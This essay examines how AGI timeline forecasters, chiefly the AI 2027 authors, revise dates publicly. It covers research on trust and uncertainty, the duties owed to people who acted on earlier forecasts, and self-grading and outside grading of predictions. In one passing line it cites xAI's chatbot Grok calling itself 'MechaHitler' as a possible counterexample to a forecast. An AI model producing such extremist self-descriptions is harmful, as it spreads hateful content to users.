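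Experiments in other fields mostly had similar results. Batteux and colleagues describe one in which people learned of a terrorist attack, then saw earlier forecasts, and judged the forecasters who had expressed uncertainty more credible and less to blame. In a study of investment forecasts that turned out wrong, people had less trust in forecasters who hadn't acknowledged uncertainty, but they didn't pull out of the investment. A study of geological forecasts found no difference between certain and uncertain ones. The investment result suggests that people can lose trust in a forecaster without changing their minds about the subject. If that holds for AI, a discredited date might not make people much less worried about AI, though in the vaccine study both kinds of confidence fell.

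Kreps and Kriner ran five survey experiments with more than 6,000 Americans on COVID-19 projections, which were both uncertain and politically charged. They found that playing down the uncertainty could raise support for science-based policy in the short term, but that later reversals might cancel the gain or even reduce trust in scientists. Criticism from leading Democrats damaged trust more than criticism from leading Republicans, possibly because people expected Democrats to side with the scientists and took their criticism more seriously. If so, criticism of AI 2027 from Yudkowsky, who shares its authors' fears, could damage trust more than the same criticism from Marcus.

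Kreps and Kriner also found that people who saw a range for future COVID-19 deaths reported less trust in scientists than people who saw a single number, according to *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023). Kerr and colleagues tested this with 2,309 people in Britain and found that a range made very little difference to trust, even for projected deaths. The results may differ partly because Kreps and Kriner asked about scientists in general, while Kerr and colleagues asked about the number and the people who had produced it.

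### Ranges and vague words

How forecasters express uncertainty seems to matter more than whether they admit it. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments with 4,249 people in total, using figures on subjects such as unemployment and migration. Some people saw only the number, others saw it with a range, and a third group read that there was some uncertainty and that the number "could be somewhat higher or lower".

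Across the four experiments, the vague sentence lowered trust in the number by 0.55 and trust in its source by 0.21. The range lowered trust in the number by only 0.15 and had no detectable effect on trust in the source. The team then ran a test on the live BBC News website, where 1,531 readers answered questions about an article on unemployment. A range of 3.7–4.1% around the headline figure of 3.9% made readers see the figure as less certain but didn't measurably reduce their trust in it or in the statisticians. Kerr and colleagues got a similar result from 10,519 people in twelve countries, who read about the share of older COVID-19 patients needing hospital care.

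AI 2027's original footnote about "somewhat longer" medians was more like the vague sentence than the range, so readers would probably have lost less trust in the authors if it had given numbers.

Forecasters who dislike giving single dates may lose some trust if they publish only a range. In one of the experiments, people who read that unemployment had fallen by between 17,000 and 215,000 trusted the figures less than people who saw a single number. When the same range came with the central estimate of 116,000, any loss of trust was too small to detect. This was only one experiment, but forecasters can easily publish a central estimate with their range.

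AGI forecasts also have much wider ranges than most of those in these experiments. Doubling the width of the unemployment range had little effect, but van der Bles and colleagues suspect that readers didn't know what counts as a wide range for unemployment. Readers can easily tell that Lifland's January 2026 interval for the Automated Coder, from mid-2027 to 2085, is wide. Some might find it admirably honest, and others might decide that such a forecast isn't useful.

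In a conference poster, Lohre (2015) reported that people trusted experts who narrowed a range more than experts who widened it. Ranges usually narrow as evidence accumulates, so this preference is not unreasonable. But it penalises forecasters who discover that they were overconfident and say so. Forecasters can avoid this penalty by publishing a wide range first.

People's existing beliefs may also affect how they react to uncertainty. When van der Bles and colleagues used migration figures, people hostile to immigration trusted the numbers less overall but reacted to the stated uncertainty in the same way as everyone else. Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025) argued in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency* that the reaction does depend on what people believe. They predicted that admitting uncertainty would reduce trust more when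 the evidence agreed with people's views. If this applies to AI, a forecaster who adds a wide range to an early date could disappoint people who were already worried.

### Do people see a revision as honest?

Gretton and colleagues found that, without a warning, changed advice lowered the authorities' ratings for trustworthiness and expertise by almost exactly the same amount. This result doesn't support the hope that revising a forecast makes forecasters look honest, even if it makes them look less competent. People may not separate the two qualities much. Among the BBC readers, ratings of the statisticians' competence and trustworthiness had a correlation of 0.80.

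Research on ranges is more mixed. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports that in early work by Johnson and Slovic, most people took a range for an environmental health risk as a sign that the government was being honest. In a follow-up, people were evenly split on this, and about a third thought the range made the government seem less competent. Johnson later re-analysed this research along with new data and found that, depending on the study, 25–49% of people saw ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8–20% saw them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. A forecaster with a large audience should therefore expect some readers to see a range as evasive.

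None of these experiments tested what happens when an expert admits a mistake. The officials in Gretton and colleagues' passages simply gave different advice, and in the vaccine study, other people's research contradicted the representative. When Lifland acknowledged errors in the timelines model and paid the critics who had found some of them, he gave people more reason to think him honest than a changed number alone would have, but also more reason to doubt the model. We can't tell from these experiments which would matter more.

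### What happens after a false alarm?

If 2027 ends without a Superhuman AI Researcher, many people will call the November 2026 forecast a false alarm, whether or not anyone slowed development. They might then ignore the next warning.

Burgeno and Joslyn cite an experiment by Kahn and Luce in which mammography patients imagined receiving a positive result that turned out to be wrong. These patients reported less trust than those who imagined an accurate result, and were more likely to say they would delay their next mammogram. This is worrying because the next test is just as useful as it was before, and skipping it could be fatal. But the patients imagined only one false alarm, so the experiment can't show whether repeated alarms do more damage or whether people get used to them.

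A forecaster who gives a milestone a 30% chance by 2027 is saying that it probably won't happen by then, so the forecast isn't a false alarm if the year passes without it. Readers who remember only the year will still feel misled, and the loss of trust can last. Burgeno and Joslyn mention an experiment on road-salting decisions in which forecast errors kept reducing trust long after the forecasts had become more accurate.

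### How much of this applies to AGI?

In the snow experiment, students also rated their trust on Tuesday, before they knew how much snow would fall. These ratings are more relevant to AGI than the headline results, because nobody knows the outcome for AGI yet either. Changing the forecast lowered them by only 0.17, 0.24 and 0.39. This surprised Burgeno and Joslyn, who had expected people to care more about consistency when they had no outcome to judge by. However, the students had seen how forecasts turned out in earlier rounds, and people who follow AGI forecasts have much less to go on. They can check predictions about benchmarks or revenue, as Todd did, but few will, and a forecaster who predicts those well might still be wrong about AGI.

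The students also didn't usually lose more trust in a forecast provider as its changes accumulated. Burgeno and Joslyn suggest that the students blamed the forecast rather than the provider. But the providers were fictional companies, and each appeared for only six rounds. Kokotajlo has published forecasts under his own name since 2021, and critics bring up the old ones whenever he publishes a new one. I expect trust in a person to depend much more on their whole record.

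People in the experiments saw the old and new forecasts within minutes of each other, while most people who followed AI 2027 saw them months apart, often in someone else's words. Gretton and colleagues' study is probably the most relevant because it tested the effect of drawing attention to a change. A headline about an expert who "delays" the end of humanity also draws attention to a change, usually before the reader has seen any explanation. An article in *Media Representations of Science during the First Wave of the COVID-19 Pandemic* offers some support from outside the laboratory. In Ireland, inconsistent scientific statements caused immediate frustration in the news and on social media, but many articles tempered it by explaining that scientific knowledge is always provisional.

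The exact effect sizes are unlikely to carry over. Two inches of snow has no obvious equivalent in years of AGI timelines, and students playing for a few dollars have less at stake than an official who has defended a policy in public. A visible revision will probably reduce trust somewhat, as it did with both snow forecasts and health advice. It's less clear that being wrong will reduce trust more, because an AGI forecaster loses trust for a revision now but may not lose it for an error until the 2030s, if ever. That gives a forecaster who cares mainly about reputation a reason not to revise an outdated date.

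Researchers could test much of this without waiting for AGI. They could show one group only the AI 2027 team's latest forecast, a second group the whole sequence of dates, and a third group the sequence with the reasons for each change. They could then ask participants separately how honest they think the team is, how competent they think it is, and how willing they are to act on its forecast. They could survey the same people again in January 2028 to learn how each group reacts once 2027 is over.

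## What do forecasters owe people who acted on the earlier dates?

A revised date may come too late for anyone who left university or spent their savings because of AI 2027, though someone who believed it and did nothing about it can change their mind without losing anything. Reliance means acting on a forecast in a way that leaves a person worse off if the forecast is wrong, and it is hard to find people who clearly relied on AI 2027.

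### Who acted on a forecast?

In their introduction to a podcast about Kokotajlo's newer work, Rodriguez and Cox say that millions of people have read AI 2027. Far fewer people have publicly described a decision they made because of it.

The best-known person to have stopped saving for retirement is Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI behave as intended. *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026) reports that he still has the retirement account he opened at Google but hasn't paid into it for about ten years. He stopped long before AI 2027 came out, so he wasn't relying on it. He also thinks humanity probably has less than a decade left, so a delay in AGI from 2027 to 2030 would give him no reason to start saving.

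On 18 November 2026, eight days after the AI 2027 forecast returned to 2027, Annapurna, a user of the forum LessWrong, asked in *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?* (2026) whether the recent shift to shorter timelines had led anyone to stop saving or work less. The first two people to reply advised against it. One argued that people who fear ending up in a permanent underclass have a reason to save more. The other pointed out that even with an 80% chance of being dead in two years, you need a plan for the other 20%. Neither had stopped saving, but the exchange shows that the same date can push people towards saving either less or more.

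Students have asked similar questions. *Should i drop uni, because of AI?* is by a first-year student who expected to graduate in mid or late 2027. The student bet that an AGI would by then do "brain work" faster, better and cheaper, so training for manual work looked like a better plan. The year matches AI 2027, but many other people were predicting something similar. *How do I plan my life in a world with rapid AI* is by a computer science student in the class of 2028 who was considering dropping out or changing subject. This student did cite forecasts, a 48% chance of AGI before 2028 on the prediction site Manifold and a median of 2030 on Metaculus, but also feared that existing AI would be enough to make graduate jobs scarce.

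Both students were still asking for advice, and there is no sign that many others went further. Wise (2026), in *Is College Dropout TikTok Telling the Truth About Gen Z?*, reports that students aren't dropping out more than earlier generations did, despite viral videos about it. A few hundred departures over AGI wouldn't show up in such data. Students do seem to be changing subjects. According to a Goldman Sachs analysis covered by Fortune (2026), enrolment in computer science and in computer programming each fell by more than 10% in 2025–26, while healthcare and engineering grew by about 3% on average. Fortune linked the shift to how exposed different jobs are to AI, which a student can worry about without having any view on when AGI will arrive.

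The most direct claim that people relied on the timelines model is secondhand. It comes from titotal, the model's critic, who wrote of having seen people base life decisions on it. *The practical value of flawed models*, a reply to titotal, gives reduced saving and delayed family planning as typical examples. Its author also gives a secondhand account of acquaintances in AI governance who had made career decisions partly because of short timelines, but knew of none who had done so because of AI 2027 alone.

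Careers advice is probably one way that forecasts influence people's decisions. 80,000 Hours made a very popular video about AI 2027 and published Todd's March 2025 article on whether AGI would arrive by 2030 on its website. People visit the site to decide what to do with their lives, so anyone publishing there should expect some readers to act on what they read.

An official's decision is even harder to trace to a forecast. Wong (2025) reports in *The AI doomers are getting doomier* that Vice President Vance said he had read AI 2027, but that doesn't show he relied on it. The columnist Ross Douthat told Kokotajlo that after reading the report he had spent about two hours thinking dark thoughts, then returned to tariffs, the new pope and his children. More readers probably reacted as Douthat did than dropped out of university.

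There is good evidence that people make sacrifices because they expect AI to transform the world soon, but little evidence that they do so because of a single published date. The lack of such evidence weakens any individual's claim against the AI 2027 authors. It matters less for a general duty to tell readers about revisions, because forecasters can know that somebody is probably relying on a forecast without knowing who.

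### The case for a duty

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon explains why people should keep promises partly through two principles that apply even when nobody has promised anything. Under his principle of due care, you must not carelessly give others false expectations about what you will do if they could lose a lot by relying on those expectations. Under his principle of loss prevention, if you have deliberately or negligently led someone to expect you to do something, and they will suffer a significant loss if you don't, you must take reasonable steps to prevent that loss.

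Suppose you mention to a neighbour that you are driving to the airport on Friday and have a spare seat, so the neighbour doesn't book a taxi. You haven't promised anything, but if you cancel the trip, you should tell the neighbour. On Scanlon's account, a timely warning can be enough, so you don't have to make the trip for the neighbour's sake.

The corresponding argument about forecasters goes like this:

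1. The forecaster invited people to rely on the forecast.
2. The forecaster could foresee that some people would, and that they would lose something if it was wrong.
3. The forecaster learns before anyone else that the forecast has changed.
4. Telling people is cheap.
5. So the forecaster must tell them.

Scanlon's principles concern expectations about a person's own conduct, whereas a forecast of AGI is mostly about the rest of the world. Still, it seems reasonable to extend them to forecasts. You should warn the neighbour because you created the expectation and can easily prevent the loss, and both would still be true if you had predicted a flood instead of your own actions.

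Some AI forecasters create expectations about their own conduct. When the head of an AI company says what AI will do by 2027, he is partly describing what his own company intends to build. The AI Futures Project wrote in April 2026 that it was tentatively planning quarterly updates, and the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* repeated the intention to update regularly. Readers who know this can reasonably take a long silence to mean that not much has changed.

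Heather Douglas, a philosopher of science, supports the second premise in *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009). She argues that scientists are as responsible as everyone else for considering the foreseeable consequences of their mistakes, and that expertise doesn't excuse recklessness or negligence. How much evidence they should demand before making a claim depends partly on what will happen if they are wrong, and false alarms and missed dangers usually cause different harms.

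But Douglas doesn't count those consequences as evidence. A forecaster who thinks complacency about AI is much worse than panic has a reason to publish quickly, warn loudly and check the work carefully, but not to report a median of 2028 when their actual median is 2030.

### Objections to the premises

A forecast isn't a promise. Kokotajlo never promised that AGI would arrive in 2027, so he broke no commitment when he later said 2030. Forecasters therefore can't be expected to stand by a date or to pay for the losses of people who trusted it. They may still have a duty to warn those people, because a duty to help prevent losses doesn't depend on having made a promise.

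The AI 2027 forecasters could also deny the first premise, since they disclosed their odds and asked nobody to treat 2027 as certain. An argument that the philosopher of science Richard Jeffrey made in the 1950s seems to support them. He argued that scientists don't need to weigh the consequences of error, because they can report probabilities and let other people decide what to do. If forecasters only report odds, perhaps readers are responsible for everything that follows.

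Disclosure limits what people can reasonably rely on. Someone who reads "30% by 2027" and acts as though it said 100% has mostly themselves to blame. But if someone relies on the 30% itself, and the forecaster's figure later falls to 10% or rises to 60%, their decision rests on odds the forecaster no longer believes. Jeffrey's division of labour works only if decision-makers have the current probabilities. Richard Rudner, whom Jeffrey was answering, had already pointed out that deciding the probability is 30% means deciding that the evidence for that number is good enough, and a forecaster can make that judgment carelessly.

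What forecasters owe also depends on which part of a forecast people were led to rely on. Douthat introduced Kokotajlo to a large audience by suggesting that some kind of machine god might be with us "by 2027". He said "might", but most listeners would have come away with a year and no probability. An author who gives interviews framed this way can't assume that people have seen the probability distribution.

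A third objection is that readers choose their own risks. An adult who empties a retirement account because of an online forecast has made their own decision. The forecaster couldn't have predicted that decision in detail, because some people save more when they expect AGI soon and others save less.

This objection is right about who should bear most of the loss. But people can't manage their risks well with outdated information, and it's hard for a forecaster to tell which revisions will matter to them. Suppose, for example, that a state agency could prepare for AGI at a cost of $1 million, and that the preparation would avoid $20 million of harm if AGI arrived by the end of 2027. The plan is worth its cost if the chance of AGI by then is above 5%. Suppose also that a household is considering spending all its savings by the end of 2027, and that being broke afterwards would be nine times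 as bad as the extra spending would be good. Spending everything makes sense only if the chance that the household will never need the money exceeds 90%.

If the odds of AGI by the end of 2027 fall from 40% to 20%, that shouldn't change either decision. But it could change the decision of a third person, such as a student who would skip a long course only if the odds were above 30%. The forecaster doesn't know these thresholds, but can publish the odds and say when they move appreciably.

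The new date may also be no more reliable than the old one. Anyone who adjusted their plans to each new forecast from the AI Futures Project would have changed them in late 2025 and then back during 2026, and might have done better by ignoring the revisions. A forecaster who doubts a new model could reasonably want to wait.

Forecasters can take a few weeks to check a calculation, but people who relied on their judgment need to know when the forecasters no longer believe an earlier date, even if the new estimate is uncertain. "We no longer believe 2028, and we don't trust our new figure much either" is useful to someone about to sign a contract. Lifland and colleagues' quick November 2026 post gave readers the new view and warned of possible errors, so it didn't overstate how much checking they had done.

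The most serious worry is that heavy obligations would silence honest forecasters. If every revision required an apology and every miss led to demands for compensation, careful people would stop publishing dates while careless ones continued. People who never give a date would owe nothing, although they influence decisions too. *The practical value of flawed models* similarly describes inaction as a bet like any other. Someone who ignores all forecasts is usually relying on an unstated one, such as that it's safe to stay in the same job.

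For this reason the duty should be light for those who did their work well. Even then, the fourth premise is only partly true. The August 2026 update came out late because the AI Futures Project was busy publishing AI 2040 and a proposal for regulation, and needed time to change and document its model. A full explanation can take weeks, but a short post saying that the dates had moved a little earlier, with details to follow, would have taken minutes. Reaching everyone who saw the old date is difficult or impossible, but Scanlon's principle requires only reasonable steps.

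The argument therefore still holds, but its conclusion is narrower. Forecasters who publish dates for a wide audience should announce any change large enough to affect a sensible person's decision. What else they owe depends on whether, and how, the original forecast went wrong.

### Notice, explanation, admission and apology

People who demand that forecasters "own" a changed date may want them to announce the change, explain it, admit fault, or apologize. Announcing the change lets readers act differently from now on. Explaining it lets them judge whether the reasons apply to their own case. Forecasters who admit fault accept that their earlier work fell below a reasonable standard, which should affect how much people trust their next forecast. Forecasters who apologize acknowledge that they owed something better to the people who relied on that work.

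| | Sound forecast that moved | Careless forecast | Forecast stated with more confidence than its author had |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Explanation | What evidence or reasoning changed | What the mistake was and how far it moved the result | What the author really believed at the time |
| Admission of fault | No | Yes | Yes |
| Apology | No | Yes, to people who relied on it | Yes, even if the date turns out right |

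Forecasters can do everything properly and still lead someone into a decision that harms them. Bernard Williams's essay *Moral Luck* describes a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We would think less of the driver if he felt only the regret a bystander feels. Williams called the further regret we expect of him agent-regret. A forecaster whose sound forecast of 2027 led a student to drop out might feel something similar, and could kindly say so. Apologising as if for a wrong would mislead readers into thinking the forecast was bad rather than unlucky.

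Careless forecasts are different, but an error doesn't prove carelessness, since careful checking can miss mistakes. The bug in AI 2027's timelines model, which exaggerated how much AI sped up research, does seem careless. titotal exposed it by running the model backwards, which the forecasters could have done themselves, and Douglas's argument implies that they should have checked more than usual because they were seeking a large audience. They admitted the errors and paid the critics. They didn't owe readers compensation, but someone who had made plans around the faulty output would have a fair claim to an apology as well as a revised forecast.

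Todd admitted a mistake in the other direction. He called his 7% forecast for a major mathematical breakthrough "woefully off" and gave a reason readers can use: he had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. He also said that he had corrected two other mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards, so his admission also gives readers a modest reason to trust him now.

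The worst case is a forecaster who publishes a date with more confidence than they have. Suppose someone privately gives AGI by 2027 a 15% chance but tells audiences that it will probably happen, because fear gets people to act. Even if AGI arrives in 2027, those audiences were misled, because they made decisions using odds the speaker didn't believe. Publishing a new date isn't enough to correct this, because readers have no reason to think it is more sincere. They first need to know what the forecaster believed before. The same is true of someone who privately expects AGI within three years but says "decades" in public to sound respectable.

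A commenter on *Consider chilling out in 2028* asked whether the AI 2027 authors honestly thought the timeline was that short, or chose a date near enough to scare people. The evidence mostly favours the authors, since 2027 was the single year they thought most likely. But 80,000 Hours notes that they expected a superhuman coder about a year and a half later than in their story, and that the excitement ran somewhat ahead of what people in the field believed. The authors gave a sincere forecast a misleading title, so they owe a clarification and an admission that they could have been clearer, but not the apology that a deliberate exaggeration would call for.

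Organisations that spread a forecast also create expectations, so they have their own duty to tell people when it changes. 80,000 Hours handled this well. On 29 January 2026 it recorded an explanation of why timelines had lengthened, but by February opinion had swung back towards shorter ones. It kept the January text, put a note at the top and added an update explaining the change. It also warned in the update that the new excitement was probably overshooting, as the earlier calm had.

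### Does the past still matter?

Mowshowitz might think this is the wrong thing to discuss. In November 2026, while scolding people for updating months too late, Mowshowitz wrote that past predictive failures "are not what is important" and that what matters is what happens next. If superintelligence could arrive in 2027, it seems strange to spend the months before then arguing about who should apologise for 2025.

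This is a good reason to put notice and explanation first. Both concern what happens next, and neither has to wait for agreement about blame. But past failures also help readers judge what happens next. METR's findings were unexpected under AI 2027's own model, and anyone using that model's filtered results to plan for 2027 needs to know that. If everyone forgets the misses, forecasters will probably repeat some of them, and readers will trust all forecasters equally.

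Mowshowitz's argument works best against long apologies for sound forecasts, which forecasters don't owe anyway. It gives less reason to dismiss someone who lost money because of a careless forecast. That person's loss is just as real if AGI is close, and admitting the mistake in a sentence or two won't delay anyone's safety work.

He also advises against plans that need more time than 2027 allows and plans that fail if nothing decisive happens in 2027. Following this advice would have prevented much of the problem. titotal gave similar advice in 2025, recommending plans that are robust to extreme uncertainty. This is clearly right for household savings, because almost anyone can prepare for a strange few years without ending up destitute if the decade turns out to be ordinary.

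Advice to hedge between short and long timelines is harder to follow in some careers. *The practical value of flawed models* argues that in AI governance there may be no good middle course. Someone who expects AGI within a few years might go into state policy at once or seek influence with the current administration. Someone who expects it in thirty years might do better to spend a decade building expertise. Mixing the two approaches could be poor preparation for either timeline. People who can't hedge depend most on a current forecast, so forecasters have the most reason to keep them informed.

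### Selling everything, or relaxing

Forecasters have a duty to people who acted on their earlier dates, whether the new date is sooner or later. For example, a saver might act on a forecast of 2027, and a planner might relax when the date moves later.

Suppose a saver who has seen AI 2027 in the news empties a $100,000 retirement account at the start of May 2025. Tax and an early-withdrawal penalty take 32%, leaving $68,000. The saver plans to spend this evenly over the 32 months to the end of 2027, or $2,125 a month.

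The planner runs emergency planning for a state agency and has a $1 million, 14-month AI plan ready to start. In January 2026 the planner reads in the Irish Examiner that Kokotajlo has "rolled back his timeline for AI doom", and shelves the plan. Non-subscribers who had used up their free articles saw only the opening paragraphs, which didn't include the caveat that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess.

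Earlier notice would have helped both of them. Kokotajlo and Lifland told Wong in August 2025 that they had extended their timeline to superintelligent AI, but the change got only half a sentence near the end of a long article. If the saver had noticed it at the end of that month, they would have had $59,500 left. If they had found out at the end of November, just after the dated note appeared on AI 2027's front page, they would have had about $53,000. If they had heard nothing until the end of 2027, they would have spent it all. Notice at any point would not have recovered the $32,000 in tax and penalties.

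The planner needed to know that the dates had moved earlier again. A plan restarted after the April 2026 update would have been ready in June 2027, and one restarted after the August update would have been ready in October 2027. If the planner learned of the change only in November 2026, the plan will be ready in January 2028, after the year in which the AI 2027 authors now expect AI research to become fully automated.

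Neither decision made sense even under the published forecasts. The saver would have run out of money in 2027, but in the worse of AI 2027's two endings people live until 2030. The planner's project was worth doing if the chance of AGI by the end of 2027 was above 5%, and by Lifland's account Kokotajlo still put that chance at about 20% in January 2026. Both readers mistook a single year for the whole forecast. They bear much of the responsibility, as does anyone who gave them the year without the odds. In the planner's case that includes the newspapers, which owe their readers coverage of the reversal as well as the delay.

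People will probably be angrier on the saver's behalf, because the loss is easy to see and there is an obvious person to blame. The planner's mistake may cost nothing, and if it does cost something, residents who never read a forecast will bear most of it. *The practical value of flawed models* suggests that it could be better to act on short timelines, since being wrong about them is embarrassing and expensive but being unprepared could be far worse. That argument is convincing for the planner, whose precaution costs little compared with the harm it might prevent, but not for the saver, who gained no protection by spending the money.

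If 2028 begins and little has changed, the planner may have hurried unnecessarily and someone else may have sold too soon. The commenter on *Consider chilling out in 2028* accepts that worried readers should then re-evaluate, and thinks people whose communication strategy depended on worrying them should too. The AI 2027 team will then owe its readers another notice, as promptly as it announced the return to 2027.

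## What should a public revision contain?

Forecasters and their critics keep track of old predictions in several ways, including dated histories, scorecards, bets and conditions set in advance. These methods help readers, but each still lets a forecaster obscure some mistakes.

### Dated histories

The AI Futures Project keeps one of the fullest records of forecast revisions in the field. Its updates plot how Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median AGI forecasts have changed since 2021, and the model's website has a separate page for each person's forecast on a given date. Anyone can look up what Kokotajlo believed on 16 August 2026, so he can't change his forecast unnoticed.

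Readers can also check many of the reasons. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project published its old and new medians for the Automated Coder with a numbered list of causes, so readers who reject one cause can discount it. Kokotajlo's explanation in August was even easier to follow. According to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, he took the model's date, narrowed the range slightly because three methods agreed, and moved it one month earlier because of how AI 2027's predictions were doing.

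It's harder to check whether two dates in the history are forecasts of the same thing. The project replaced its lowest milestone in 2025, and in August 2026 it decided that its dates would assume no slowdown. It then edited its supplementary materials to match. That was sensible, but an edit like this should have a dated note, because anyone who reads only the new text won't learn that the earlier dates were based on mixed assumptions.

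As the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported, METR's public report leaves out some of the evidence behind the return to 2027, and a history of forecast dates can't supply it.

A regular schedule helps because it stops forecasters from publishing only when the news suits them. After April, the project published its planned quarterly updates late, in mid-August and on 10 November, and made the delay clear by calling them "Q2.5" and "Q3.5".

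### Grading your own predictions

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded AI 2027's predictions for 2025. They gave each numerical prediction a pace, where 1 means events moved as fast as the scenario predicted and 0.5 means half as fast.

In the story, for example, the leading AI company was worth $500 billion by June 2025. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the story came out in April and reached $500 billion in October. Growth that was predicted to take two months took six, about a third of the predicted pace. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, also rose in the story from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best score was 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13. But OpenAI's revenue slightly beat the prediction, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion.

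Lifland and Kokotajlo combined the results into an overall pace of about 65%, which they could turn into dates. In the story, AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. The start of 2027 is 21 months after publication. At 65% of the story's pace, those months become 21 ÷ 0.65, or about 32 months, which gives December 2027. The end of 2027 is 33 months after publication, which becomes about 51 months, or mid-2029. They then moved this period to mid-2028 through mid-2030 because they expected growth in computing power and staff to slow.

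The 65% depends on how they averaged the predictions. Averaging first within categories such as compute and revenue, then across categories, gave 58–66%. Counting each prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The dates below come from the same simple division, without the adjustment for slower growth.

| Average used | Pace | Coding automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
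| By category, lowest figure | 58% | April 2028 | January 2030 |
| Headline figure | 65% | December 2027 | July 2029 |
| Single predictions, mean | 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| Single predictions, median | 84% | May 2027 | July 2028 |

The averages differ because seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power, which mostly grew on schedule. Suppose, with invented numbers, that those seven each had a pace of 1 and the other eight, spread over four categories, each had a pace of 0.55. The average is (7 × 1 + 8 × 0.55) ÷ 15, or 76%, if every prediction counts equally, and (1 + 4 × 0.55) ÷ 5, or 64%, if every category does.

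Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred categories because they are much less sure what a given amount of computing power will achieve than how much of it companies will have. That's a good reason, and they published the other averages too. But readers can't tell whether they chose the method before or after seeing its result. The lower figure made their story look worse, so they weren't favouring their past views. It did fit what they believed in February, when Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation was 2029, and people can also be biased towards their present views.

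A note added in July put the pace at about 75% based on new data, and the August update gave 70–90%. By then the graders had dropped older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, where SWE-bench had fallen far short. They had also split one estimate of AI's help with research into two. Dropping old predictions is defensible because they reveal little about the current pace, but the August figure isn't directly comparable with February's.

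The starting point can matter as much as the average. The AI Futures Project explained that when it wrote AI 2027, it overestimated how much AI was already speeding up research because METR hadn't yet published its study finding that AI slowed programmers down. Suppose the scenario predicted that the speedup would rise from 1.3 to 1.5, but it actually rose from 1.1 to 1.3. The increase matches the prediction, but someone who compares the actual final figure with the scenario's starting point will conclude that nothing changed.

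Forecasters who grade themselves also decide what evidence counts. AI 2027 predicted that AI systems in ordinary use would no longer cause incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024. Then xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Lifland and Kokotajlo listed this as a possible counterexample, but noted that their prediction excluded behaviour that users had deliberately prompted, and did not decide whether the incident counted. In August they called public interest in AI their biggest miss, then wondered whether they had chosen the wrong survey to measure it. They may have, but forecasters seldom question a survey that supports their forecast.

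To their credit, Lifland and Kokotajlo also marked some of their successes as easy, and admitted that China had not merged its AI projects by mid-2026, although the story said it would. A reader on their LessWrong page raised a problem that more candour wouldn't solve. Nobody can grade a claim that a model is "aligned" until something goes badly wrong, so the predictions that matter most for catastrophe mostly go ungraded.

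Self-grading is more informative when other people have answered the same questions. Respondents to a survey of AI forecasts expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, and the actual score was 81%, so AI 2027 was not the only forecast that was too high. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* adds that a good benchmark forecast doesn't validate anyone's AGI date. Two people can predict the same scores and disagree by decades about AGI if one of them thinks benchmarks measure the wrong thing.

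### Letting other people grade

Outside graders have less reason to be lenient, but they still have to choose which claims to grade. The AI Forecast Ledger picks the "loudest" claims and has chosen eleven so far. For each one, it publishes a grading rule, archived evidence and a dated history of its own verdicts, and two AI models check the result blind. Few forecasters are as open about their own changes as the ledger is. For example, its file on Geoffrey Hinton's prediction about radiologists shows that it withdrew the claim for regrading one day after listing it.

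However, the checks don't help if the rule is wrong. The Ledger's rule for Hinton is based on whether demand for radiologists fell, which isn't what he predicted. Whoever wrote the rule had decided the question before the two AI models gave the same verdict.

The Ledger also leaves out probabilities. It credits its one hit, an AI gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had bet on it against Paul Christiano. According to a participant in the discussion under Yudkowsky's post about Open Philanthropy, Yudkowsky had given it a 16% chance and Christiano 8%. These forecasts have Brier scores of 1.41 and 1.69, where lower is better. Yudkowsky did better, but a list of hits and misses doesn't show that he also thought the event was unlikely.

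Even a long record can be scored in more than one way. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the industry, has graded 69 of its own forecasts since 2018 and found 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Its success rate is 48% if only full hits count and 57% if partial hits earn half a point. Neither rate accounts for how difficult the forecasts were.

Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like* has a better reputation than any of these. His organisation says it "held up well", and Astral Codex Ten thought that someone who missed the date could take it for a slightly garbled history of the following four years. Nardo (2026) checked it claim by claim in *Forecasting alpha is running out* and reached a more mixed conclusion. The essay was right about the size of the largest training run in 2024, and it correctly predicted that chatbots would learn to write notes to themselves and then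 become agents. It wrongly predicted a flood of AI propaganda, an internet split into ideological blocs, and AI changing people's political opinions. Kokotajlo has admitted that he was wrong about propaganda.

Nardo lists five successes, mostly technical, and four failures, mostly political. A grader could fairly call the essay a triumph or a failure, depending on whether they care more about capabilities or politics. Nardo finds the same split in AI 2027. The split matters for the current forecast because politics will largely decide whether anyone slows down in 2027.

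The way a revision describes a delay also affects how bad it sounds. *Checking in on AI-2027* found that the predictions for August 2025 came true in September, and called them late by weeks, not months. The same delay sounds worse as a pace. If five months of predicted progress took six, progress ran at 83% of the predicted pace. The post also shows how to handle a mistake. When a reader pointed out that the post had used a newer version of a benchmark than AI 2027 did, the author noted the error at the top and thanked the reader by name.

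### Betting on it

A bet costs the loser money, and neither side can change the terms afterwards. On its *About Us* page, the AI Futures Project offers to bet with anyone who disagrees with AI 2027. It also offers $100 for each error found and at least $250 for changing the team's mind about an important forecast. The bounties may be more useful to readers than the bets, because people can collect them before anyone knows whether the forecasts were right.

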